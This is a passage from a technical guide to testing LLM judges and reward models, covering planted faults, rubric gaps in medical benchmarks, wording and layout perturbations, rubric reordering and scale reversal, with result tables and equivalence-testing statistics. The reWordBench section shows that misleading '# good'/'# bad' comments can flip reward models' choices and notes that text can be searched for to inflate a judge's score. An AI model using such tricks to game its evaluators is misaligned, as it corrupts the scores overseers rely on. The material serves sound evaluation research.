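| Delete the sentence about the fee | 2 | Fail | The judge missed the fault |
| "$5" becomes "$50" | None | Pass | The rubric has a gap |
| Delete "and your receipt" | None | Pass | The rubric has a gap |

The $50 reply is plainly worse than the original and might discourage the customer from returning the headphones. But it states the right number of days, mentions a fee, and promises nothing beyond the policy, so a person who applied the three criteria literally would pass it too. The judge's pass should not lower its detection rate, because the correct verdict under this rubric is still a pass. If the shop cares about the fee being right, though, this result should count against the evaluation as a whole.

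To confirm a gap in the rubric, the tester can add the criterion "It gives the correct amount of the fee" and have the judge grade both versions again. If the original still passes and the $50 reply now fails, the missing criterion was the problem. If the $50 reply still passes, the judge misses the fault even when told to look for it. Separate verdicts on each criterion help, especially when a fault targets a single criterion, because two mistakes can cancel out in a total score.

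Medical benchmarks seem to have large gaps of this kind. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, and had another model, which didn't see the rubrics, insert one error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 HealthBench pairs, and in 80% of reviews they said the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then graded both versions with each benchmark's own rubrics. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

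| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Faulty version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1 | 57.7 | 11.2 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1 | 76.6 | 7.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0 | 89.2 | 3.7 |

On HealthBench, the score fell in 73% of cases where the answer wrongly told a patient to wait instead of seeking care. It fell in only 20% of cases with a wrong dose and 16% with a wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target, and it rose in about 12% of each. Yet the reviewers unanimously agreed that the wrong doses and thresholds they saw could change treatment. Rubric writers can foresee that urgency will matter, but they can hardly list every dose an answer might mention.

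A tie alone doesn't show whether the judge or the rubric was at fault, but several of the study's other results suggest the rubrics were. HealthBench Professional has the most ties and the fewest criteria, about 2 per question compared with 11 on HealthBench. When Farrow and colleagues regraded one set of HealthBench pairs with two newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common outcome. Even when a judge catches an error, the total may change little under a rubric like HealthBench's. *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes the scoring as "compensatory", meaning that points gained on some criteria can offset points lost on others.

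The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that removed criteria from long rubrics full of specific facts. GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to grade answers from MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have a correct and a false answer. On 195 of the hardest pairs, it gave both answers the same score only 3.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts, it did so 39% of the time. The judge and the answers hadn't changed, so the missing criteria must have caused the increase.

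Coverage is also a matter of degree. A criterion such as "the response must be medically accurate" covers every factual error in principle, but the judge has to know the facts to catch them. With a general rubric like this, GPT-4.1 distinguished correct from false answers moderately well on the hard pairs, scoring 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, scored 0.40, so it tended to favour the false answers. With the specific rubrics, GPT-4.1 scored 0.79 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.74. The model that wrote those rubrics had seen text from the research abstracts that the correct answers came from, so rubrics written without that help would probably do less well.

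Farrow and colleagues also tried adding criteria that name each type of error. On a subset of HealthBench, the added criteria caught 91% of invented evidence, whereas the original rubrics had lowered the score for only 19% in the main experiment. But the judge also often flagged genuine studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. A new criterion therefore needs testing on good outputs as well as faulty ones.

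### Whether current judges still miss faults

Recent judges still show some of the failures found in 2024. They catch many planted errors when they have the evidence to check them, but they still miss omissions and sometimes excuse errors they have noticed. In the MAWILE test, the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Luna missed over a third of degraded MT-Bench outputs. This and the other newer studies use different outputs and faults from FBI, so their percentages can't show how much judges have improved.

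Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six open-weight models from 2025 as judges of agents that work with medical records, looking up test results and ordering drugs or referrals. Ghafouri took runs that had passed two sets of automatic checks and made 416 faulty copies, with errors such as a tenfold dose or the wrong patient. The table shows how well the judges told the copies from the originals when asked to examine each step. Δ is paired discrimination, averaged over the six judges.

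| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the responses from the records system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Missing evidence explains much of the judges' apparent poor performance here. A judge that sees only the final answer can't detect that the agent skipped a blood test, and a judge without the records can't check whether the agent copied a value correctly. Changing the instructions mattered less. With the same evidence, switching between a general question, a step-by-step review and a safety checklist changed Δ by at most 0.10.

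When shown everything, the judges flagged 98% of the wrong-patient errors, 93% of the wrong doses and 95% of the skipped laboratory checks, but only 49% of the cases where the agent misreported a value from the records. They caught fewer of these misreported values when they saw the agent's reasoning, perhaps because it made the false value seem plausible. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts that had wrongly passed a run. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but, as in FBI, did not penalise the error. Adding a criterion that any such contradiction must fail the run would show whether these judges misunderstood what counted as a fault or ignored it.

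MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 27B with medical training, did worse overall than the general model. It was also the only judge to miss any of the most dangerous overdoses, passing four of the nine.

Omissions are harder for judges to detect. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo missed 64% of the answers from which a key fact had been removed when it graded them alone, and 68 of 69 when it also had a rubric. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in judges that compare AI-drafted doctor's notes with appointment transcripts. They measured how reliably eight judge designs scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with 0.5 as chance. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

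An omission leaves nothing suspicious in the note, so the judge has to work out what should be there. The model did this successfully when it first listed the facts established in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Rewording the prompt and taking a vote among several verdicts didn't solve the problem. In the shop example, the model would list the 30 days, the receipt and the fee from the policy before looking at the reply. This list is in effect a rubric for that specific case, and it would catch a reply that leaves out the receipt, which the shop's own three criteria allow.

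A judge that does well on planted faults can still produce mostly false alarms in real use, where faults are rarer than in tests. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of an agent's runs contained a fault, rising to 63% if 5% did.

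## Changing an output's wording or layout but not its quality

A judge can also wrongly reject a good output because its wording or layout differs from that of the outputs it usually passes. To check for this, the tester paraphrases, reformats, lengthens or shortens the output and counts how often the verdict changes.

### What to check before calling a flip an error

A flawed edit can make a sound judge look unstable, and each kind of edit can go wrong in its own way:

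| Edit | What must stay the same | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Every word, and any layout that carries meaning | Extra indentation stops a Python program from running |
| Paraphrase | Facts, numbers, conditions and the strength of each claim | "We may keep $5" becomes "We will keep $5" |
| Lengthening | Facts and promises | A new sentence offers a refund "within two days", which isn't in the policy |
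| Shortening | Everything the rubric requires | The fee disappears along with the small talk |

Layout changes are the easiest to check, because a program can strip out spaces and line breaks and compare what remains. A reader has to check the other edits, and should also confirm that the rubric doesn't reward or penalise length, since some legitimately do.

Hedges are easy to lose in a paraphrase. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the scientific sentences became more or less certain, as did 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to add certainty as to remove it. The exact rates are uncertain, because another model made the comparisons and people often disagree about how certain a sentence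 sounds. Still, a tester who doesn't check whether a paraphrase keeps the original's hedges may wrongly fault a judge of medical answers for changing its score when the meaning has changed.

Text added to lengthen an answer may also make it better or worse. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers, and confirmed with human raters that such rewrites preserved quality. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored the longer answers about 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. Because of the human check, this small rise looks like a real preference for length.

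### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues released their harness in February 2026 through RAND, a nonprofit research institution. Its three layout tests, defined in RAND's *Reliability Tests*, add blank lines, scatter extra spaces within sentences, and indent lines. Other tests paraphrase, expand or condense the output. For comparison, the harness also sends unchanged items repeatedly and runs "label flip" tests, which invert an output so that the correct verdict changes. If the judge uses a graded scale, another test writes new outputs aimed at each score level. Two more tests edit agents' transcripts.

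The researchers tried the harness on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains argumentative essays by school students, which judges score from 1 to 6. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful requests more generally, and AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks such as fraud or harassment. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. For AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet, whose written reasoning sometimes contradicted its score.

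People reviewed the variants before the judges saw them. They changed none of those for PERSUADE, FORTRESS and HarmBench, whereas the damaged agent transcripts needed heavy editing. The lack of changes is surprising given how often models alter hedges, though hedges may matter little for judging whether an answer is harmful.

The table shows how often the judges gave the expected score, as a percentage averaged over the four judges.

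| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, repeated | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Blank lines | 35.0 | 61.7 | 72.5 |
| Extra spaces | 52.5 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| Indentation | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
| Shorter | 47.5 | none | 72.5 |
| Label flip | none | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting harm reliability more than changes in wording do. The strongest support comes from HarmBench, where the scores for layout changes are 7 to 18 points below the score for unchanged items, while the scores for paraphrases and longer versions are slightly above it. The results on FORTRESS are the opposite, as paraphrases lower the score by 26 points and extra spaces barely lower it.

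The low layout scores on PERSUADE are weak evidence about the effect of layout. The harness compares each score with the expected one, not with the judge's own earlier score, and the judges matched the expected score on only 37.5% of unchanged essays. If a judge gives an essay a 4 instead of the expected 3 both before and after the edit, it fails both times, even though the edit didn't change its score. The judges also did 15 points better on essays with stray spaces than on unchanged ones. Stray spaces are very unlikely to have helped, so differences of this size are probably noise.

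With only ten items per test, the scores are likely to be noisy. (Some of the HarmBench scores, such as 53.33%, fit fifteen items better.) A judge that gets 7 of 10 right could have a true accuracy of about 35% to 93%, and even one that is right on all ten could have a true error rate of up to 31%. Averaging over four judges helps less than it seems to, because they all graded the same few items.

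Samples this small can still expose a serious fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on only 3 of the 10 inverted FORTRESS responses, so it very likely misjudges at least a third of such responses. But small samples are weak grounds for ranking judges. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on HarmBench and FORTRESS, at less than a twentieth of Sonnet's cost per point of accuracy, and the researchers say it tends to be the most reliable. A team could reasonably shortlist it, but should test it on more items before choosing it.

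Each AgentHarm test used sixteen transcripts. The tests measure detection with edits that make the agent break the rubric, and false alarms with edits that make or keep its behaviour acceptable.

| Judge | Bad transcripts failed | Good transcripts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

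Opus seems too lenient here and Gemini too strict, but each is only three transcripts behind the leading judges. Even if Opus and GPT-4o disagreed on only those three, all three would favour the same judge by chance a quarter of the time.

### reWordBench and CALM

Larger tests of the same kind exist for reward models, which score outputs during training. Most reward models learn from examples of good and bad answers and have no written rubric. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench from pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. They applied 28 kinds of edit to the answers, the task or both, and measured how much less often each of ten leading reward models from late 2024 preferred the better answer. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of these models before and after some of the edits. The second is a language model that compares two answers, much as a pairwise judge does.

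| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks around the text | 91 → 92 | 95 → 95 |
| Paraphrase the task and both answers | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 |
| Replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 |
| Swap the two answers' ways of marking the final result in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 |
| Add the comment "# bad" to both programs | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 |
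| Add "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 |

The last two rows are a controlled comparison. Comments don't affect what a program does, and adding the same comment to both programs made no difference. When the comments differed, both models usually chose the wrong program, so they must have treated the comments as evidence of quality. People can also deliberately search for text that raises a judge's score, so this is a security problem as well as a stability problem.

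In the mathematics problems, the result was always in a box in the better answer and under a heading in the worse one. Wu and colleagues suspected that the models had learned this pattern, and the fall in accuracy after the formats were swapped supports their suspicion. The original test set could not have revealed the problem, because format and correctness always went together there.

These drops in accuracy may understate the number of flips, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in Yorke's runs.

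CALM measures how often an edit changes a judge's verdict. Ye and colleagues had six judges from 2024 choose between two answers, edited one of the answers, and asked again. They also repeated the request unchanged to get a baseline. They report the share of verdicts that stayed the same, which the table converts into the percentage that changed. They tested the first two edits on questions with factual answers and the fake citations on a different set, where the choice between answers was closer, so each set has its own baseline.

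| Judge | Repeat, factual set | Longer | Emotional tone | Repeat, other set | Fake citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.2 | 10.0 | 19.6 | 9.4 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1.0 | 8.5 | 34.7 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 2.3 | 30.1 | 7.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 34.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 34.9 | 9.6 | 22.1 |

The baseline matters most for the fake citations. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts when a fake citation was added, but it changed 14.4% when nothing had changed, so the citation may have had no effect. The effect on ChatGPT is clear, because it changed 33.8% of its verdicts against a baseline of 9.4%.

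Such baselines also depend heavily on the items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each always gave the same verdict on roughly a third of 29 questions, but changed more than 20% of their verdicts on eight others. The baseline should therefore come from the same items as the edited versions.

Emotional tone caused the most flips on the factual set, but not all of those flips are clearly errors. The edits could turn plain arithmetic into a lament about the cruelty of reality, and the judges tended to prefer the plain version. A person might prefer it too, unless the rubric told them to consider only correctness.

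The preference for longer answers seems much weaker in newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models from April 2026, and found a length bias below 0.011 in all of them. For comparison, they call position bias severe when it exceeds 0.10. They used a single pairwise rubric, so a judge that scores answers one at a time under another rubric could still favour length.

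### Showing that a shift is negligible

Suppose the shop's judge scores replies from 0 to 100, and the tester wants to know whether paraphrasing shifts the average score. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no shift and measures the evidence against that assumption. A small test rarely provides enough evidence to reject it, so "no significant shift" may only mean that there was too little data.

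An equivalence test assumes that the true shift is large enough to matter, rather than zero, and checks whether there is enough evidence to reject that assumption. The tester decides in advance how large a shift would matter, say 2 points in either direction. The usual method, TOST ("two one-sided tests"), uses one test to rule out a fall of 2 points or more and another to rule out a rise of 2 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can call the average shift negligible. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

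In two possible results, paraphrasing raises the average score by 1 point, and the score changes have a standard deviation of 5.

| Replies | 95% interval | Significant shift? | 90% interval | Negligible shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −1.1 to 3.1 | No | −0.7 to 2.7 | Not shown |
| 400 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | 0.6 to 1.4 | Yes |

A tester with 400 replies can claim both that paraphrasing has an effect and that the effect is too small to matter, but 25 replies are too few to support either claim.

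*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows why the margin matters. Two judges had to find the step at which an agent had gone wrong in each of 285 transcripts. After a model paraphrased the reasoning at that step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.40 points (95% interval −2.15 to 4.91) and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.35 (−2.70 to 3.50). Neither change was significant. The intervals exclude changes of 5 points, but a tester who cared about changes of 2 points would need more transcripts.

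*Judging a Review by its Cover*, a 2026 study, applies both kinds of test to peer reviews of conference papers. It uses 674 human reviews and 4,044 rewrites by language models, about six per review. GPT-5-mini scored them all on 29 published metrics for qualities such as depth, fairness and constructiveness. To account for the number of metrics, the study requires a p-value below 0.05/29, or about 0.0017, for each test. The table shows how many metrics had each pair of results.

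| | Negligible shift shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant shift** | 1 | 22 |
| **No significant shift** | 6 | 0 |

The metric in the top left measures how relevant a review is. Rewriting raised its average by 0.012 on a five-point scale, which is detectable with this many reviews but too small to matter. One metric for a review's overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100. Most of the metrics that held steady measure something specific, such as the number of insights or the presence of criticism. Most of the broad ones, such as comprehensiveness and fairness, shifted. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 24 of the 29 metrics had the same pair of results.

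Some of these shifts may be legitimate. Three graduate students checked 50 of the rewrites, and 94% of their judgments were that both versions would give the paper's author essentially the same feedback. But a rewrite can keep the feedback and improve its tone, and tone is arguably part of being constructive. The study also treats the roughly six rewrites of each review as independent evidence, which overstates the amount of data. However, its reported averages and spreads imply that two more metrics, for literature comparison and theoretical contributions, should have passed the equivalence test with 4,044 pairs.

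The study sets each metric's margin at 0.2 standard deviations of the score changes, so a noisier metric gets a wider margin. The number of insights fell by 0.36 on average, well within its margin of 1.06, so this metric counts as robust. But the standard deviation of the changes was 5.3, so the count for a single review often changed by several insights, which is too much variation for assessing one reviewer.

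*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chooses its margin in a better way. It allows 3 points on a 100-point scale because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than human raters usually disagree by. The tester also needs to set the margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin will make any shift look negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins after seeing the results, so it claims only that the data rule out shifts as large as those margins or larger. When a margin is too wide to be useful, it treats the result as inconclusive.

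### A judge that gives every output the same score

A judge that gives every output 7 out of 10 has a flip rate of zero and an average shift of zero, so neither the flip rate nor an equivalence test would expose it. Its accuracy on reWordBench wouldn't drop, because it can't tell the better answer from the worse one even before the edit. The Judge Reliability Harness is more likely to catch it, since a constant score can't match expected scores that vary, but this is because the harness mixes stability with accuracy.

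A nearly constant judge causes the same problem and is harder to spot. Suppose a judge passes 95 of 100 replies, fails five at random, and then fails a different five after a paraphrase. It gives the same verdict on 90 replies, but that is no better than chance, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with this pass rate would agree on 90.5 replies on average (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report agreement corrected for chance alongside the raw figure. The correction exposes this judge, but testers need faulty outputs to find out whether a judge with more varied verdicts would detect a real fault.

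Training a model for stability can make the difference visible. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(y′))²

Here R is the model's score, y is the answer, y′ is its paraphrase, s is the human score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A constant score would make the second term zero, so only the first term stops the model from ignoring the answer. On chat questions, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy after edits from 15.3 to 7.9 points and raised accuracy on the edited pairs from 78.3% to 82.6%. On safety questions, the drop also shrank, from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs (from 84.6% to 78.9%) than on the edited ones (from 75.3% to 73.1%).

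Current judges can also miss edits that should change the verdict, even when they correctly ignore most edits that shouldn't. On FORTRESS, the four judges in Dev and colleagues' test gave the expected verdict on about 80% of responses with extra spaces or indentation, but on only half of the inverted responses. Chen and colleagues found a wider gap with seven judges of scientific claims. They set each judge's threshold for a changed verdict so that the verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the edits that shouldn't matter. On average, verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of those edits, but changed on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the seven, missed 44% of the edits that should have changed its verdict.

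## Rewording, reordering or renumbering a rubric but not its meaning

The tests in the last two sections changed the output and kept the rubric the same. A tester can also keep the output exactly the same and reword, reorder or renumber the rubric to see whether the judge's score changes. The tester has to check that the new version of the rubric still requires the same things, but doesn't have to decide whether an edit made the output better or worse.

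Suppose the shop decides to score replies from 1 to 5, with a description of each score, from "1 = Very poor" to "5 = Excellent". The tester could change the rubric in several ways:

| Change | Example | How to confirm that the meaning is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder | List the description of 5 first and that of 1 last | A program checks that every line is still there |
| Relabel | Use the grades E to A instead of 1 to 5 | A program converts the letters back |
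| Reverse the scale | "5 = Excellent" becomes "1 = Excellent" | A program subtracts each score from 6 |
| Reword | "Mentions the fee" becomes "tells the customer about the charge" | People compare the two versions |

### Changing the order and labels of the scores

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) became interested in such changes while using a judge to score a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

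They then had five judges score the same answers from 1 to 5 under several versions of a prompt. The baseline listed the descriptions from 1 up to 5. Other versions listed them from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numerals with letter grades or Roman numerals. For each version p, the researchers compared the score of every answer i with its baseline score, using two measures:

flip rate = (1/n) Σ 1[sᵢ⁽ᵖ⁾ ≠ sᵢ⁽⁰⁾]

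mean absolute deviation = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ⁽ᵖ⁾ − sᵢ⁽⁰⁾|

Here n is the number of answers, sᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the baseline score of answer i, and sᵢ⁽ᵖ⁾ is its score under version p. The bracket equals 1 if the two scores differ and 0 if they match. If five answers score 4, 4, 3, 5 and 2 at baseline and 4, 3, 3, 5 and 4 under version p, two of the five scores have changed, so the flip rate is 40%. The mean absolute deviation is (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6 points.

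The table gives the flip rates, as percentages, on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers in which every question has its own rubric.

| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letter grades | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
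| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 |

Most of the changes were small. When the list ran from 5 to 1, the scores that changed moved by an average of about 1.2 points for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B (the mean absolute deviation divided by the flip rate).

Agreement with human graders didn't fall when the rubric listed scores from 5 to 1. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584, although nearly a quarter of its scores changed. Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.509 to 0.522, although nearly half of its scores changed. These results give no reason to prefer the conventional order. Li and colleagues therefore suggest trying unconventional formats, but the format that helped depended on the judge.

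Their largest flip rate for GPT-4o, 45.5% of its BiGGen Bench scores, came from adding a reference answer worth 5 points to the prompt. The baseline prompt had no reference answer, so this gave the judge new information, such as the correct solution to a problem. A good judge should change some of its scores after seeing that, and agreement with human scores did generally improve. This flip rate therefore doesn't measure instability in the way the others do.

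The researchers also tried reference answers worth 1 to 4 points, and several judges then tended to give other answers a score close to the reference's. That looks more like a fault, since a 2-point example shouldn't make a different answer worth 2.

### Favouring a position in the list

A judge that chooses among five descriptions is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and it may choose an option because of its position in the list. This is hard to detect from ordinary scores, because if the description for a score of 5 comes last and the judge keeps choosing it, the reason may be its position or the quality of the answers.

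Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separate these explanations with what they call balanced permutations. The judge scores each output ten times, with the options in a different order each time. Five orders are rotations of the ascending list (12345, 23451 and so on), and five are rotations of the descending list (54321, 43215 and so on), so each score appears twice in each position. A judge that gave every output a 4, wherever the 4 was in the list, would choose each position 20% of the time. Any consistent departure from 20% shows a preference for a position.

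On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the first and last options close to 20% of the time each. A tester therefore can't assume that every judge favours the first option.

Telling the judges in the prompt to ignore the order left the preference almost unchanged, and writing the options as prose made it about a fifth stronger. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, weakened it by about a third. For five of the six judges, the preference was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

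The order of the criteria can also matter when a judge scores several of them in one response. Xu and colleagues tested 60 combinations of judge and criterion, and in 58 the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list. Moving a criterion changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Reordering criteria was also the most disruptive meaning-preserving change in the MAWILE run described earlier.

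These shifts can affect which answer wins. The researchers ranked four candidate answers to each question, first using the usual order of options and then using the average over the ten balanced orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and dataset. Ties may account for some of these changes. Four answers scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often tie, but averages over ten orders seldom do, so averaging can pick a single winner where there was none before. That would help explain why GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no preference for a position, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of questions.

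Repeating the request with the same order doesn't remove the judge's position bias. Averaging over ten balanced orders improved agreement with human ratings. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of that improvement, while averaging ten runs with the same order gave only 8%.

### Rewording the question

Rewording is a riskier test, because a program can't confirm that two sentences ask for the same thing. The main benchmark is JudgeSense, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose current version has 880 items and 25 judges. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often verdicts changed when a request was reworded than when it was repeated exactly. Each figure is an average over the judges that gave the same verdict on at least 90% of exact repeats.

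| Task | Possible verdicts | Extra changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

Coherence stands out partly because its five-point scale gives a verdict more ways to change. When the researchers merged 4 and 5 into "high" and the other scores into "low", the figure for coherence fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A scale with two verdicts can also hide a change, since a judge that moves from a confident yes to a hesitant one still outputs yes. On a five-point scale, the same shift might turn a 5 into a 4.

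The judges differed widely. Rewording the coherence question raised the share of changed verdicts by 33.2 points for Llama 3 8B, an older small model, but by only 6.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 7.2 for Kimi K3. A recent, capable model can still be sensitive to rewording, since the increase for Claude Opus 4.7 was 18.0 points.

In the withdrawn version of JudgeSense, the template that reversed the answers asked whether a response contained factual errors and told the judge to answer NO if it was accurate. Given an accurate statement, a perfect judge would answer NO to that question and YES to "Is this statement factually correct?" The benchmark compared only the words YES and NO, so it counted these two correct answers as a disagreement.

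The apparent flip rate was almost the same for every judge, which pointed to a mistake in the benchmark, because real sensitivity to wording would presumably vary from one model to another. Bellibatlu and colleagues have discarded the figure, and all the current templates use YES and NO in the same direction.

Negation can also cause the judge to make real mistakes. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested judges of customer-support conversations with rubrics in English and Korean. Writing a requirement as a negation reduced agreement far more in Korean than in English. In one case, the model correctly identified what the support agent had done but then applied the negated rule backwards. A tester studying such mistakes needs to convert the answers to a common meaning before comparing them, or they can't distinguish the judge's errors from the benchmark's.

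Another way to deal with noise is to compare the most common verdicts over many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* did this with ten questions and two judges, running each of two prompts 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and judge. This suggests that the choice of prompt can affect the verdict, but a majority can also change by chance when the votes are nearly even. One of the prompts also included step-by-step instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference.

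### Reversing the scale

A judge might follow the descriptions in a rubric, or it might simply give bigger numbers to better outputs. To find out, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the descriptions and reversed their numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They then mapped each new score s back to the original five-point scale:

s̃ = 6 − s

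On a scale from 1 to 10, the formula is 11 − s.

Suppose the judge gives the headphones reply a 4 on the usual scale. On the reversed scale it should give a 2, which maps back to 4. If it gives a 4 again, that maps back to 2, two points below its original score. A score of 3 maps back to itself, so a judge that gave every reply a 3 would pass this test.

A tester who reverses a rubric's scale has to change every mention of it. For example, one of the standard prompts in this study includes an instruction to give 4 or below if there is even a minor flaw, which has to become 2 or above on the reversed scale. If the tester reversed the descriptions but kept the old instruction, the prompt would contradict itself, and any change in the scores would be weak evidence of a fault in the judge.

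Kim and colleagues also ran the standard rubric twice and calculated the disagreement that repetition doesn't account for:

excess disagreement = A_floor − A_flip

The floor agreement, A_floor, is the share of outputs that get the same score on two identical requests. The flip agreement, A_flip, is the share whose standard score matches the reversed score after mapping back. The result equals the excess flip rate from the first section. The table shows five of the seven judges on SummEval.

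| Judge | Floor agreement | Flip agreement | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

(The difference for gpt-5.4 appears to be 0.043 because of rounding.)

Gemma-4-31B and gpt-5.4 have similar flip agreement, 0.808 and 0.819, but noise explains much less of Gemma's disagreement. When requests were repeated unchanged, Gemma gave the same score 97.7% of the time, while gpt-5.4 changed about 14% of its scores. After subtracting this noise, Gemma's excess disagreement is four times as large as gpt-5.4's.

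This doesn't show that Gemma is four times as sensitive to the direction of the scale, because noise also shrinks the excess, as with the coin-tossing judge in the first section. Bellibatlu and colleagues give a formula for the quantity that this kind of subtraction estimates. For one item it is

½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

where pₖ and qₖ are the chances that the judge gives verdict k under each version of the prompt. Suppose a judge always gives a reply a 4 under one version and always a 3 under the other. The excess is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. A noisier judge gives a 4 on 60% of requests and a 3 on 40%, and the other version swaps those percentages. Its most common score also drops from 4 to 3, but its excess is only ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04. The floor agreement of gpt-5.4 is below JudgeSense's 90% threshold, so its small excess is weak evidence of robustness.

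The choice between these two judges depends on how the shop would use them. If it will always use the standard scale, Gemma's scores will at least be repeatable, although they partly depend on the scale's direction, which is arbitrary. Scores from gpt-5.4 depend less clearly on direction but vary more from one request to the next.

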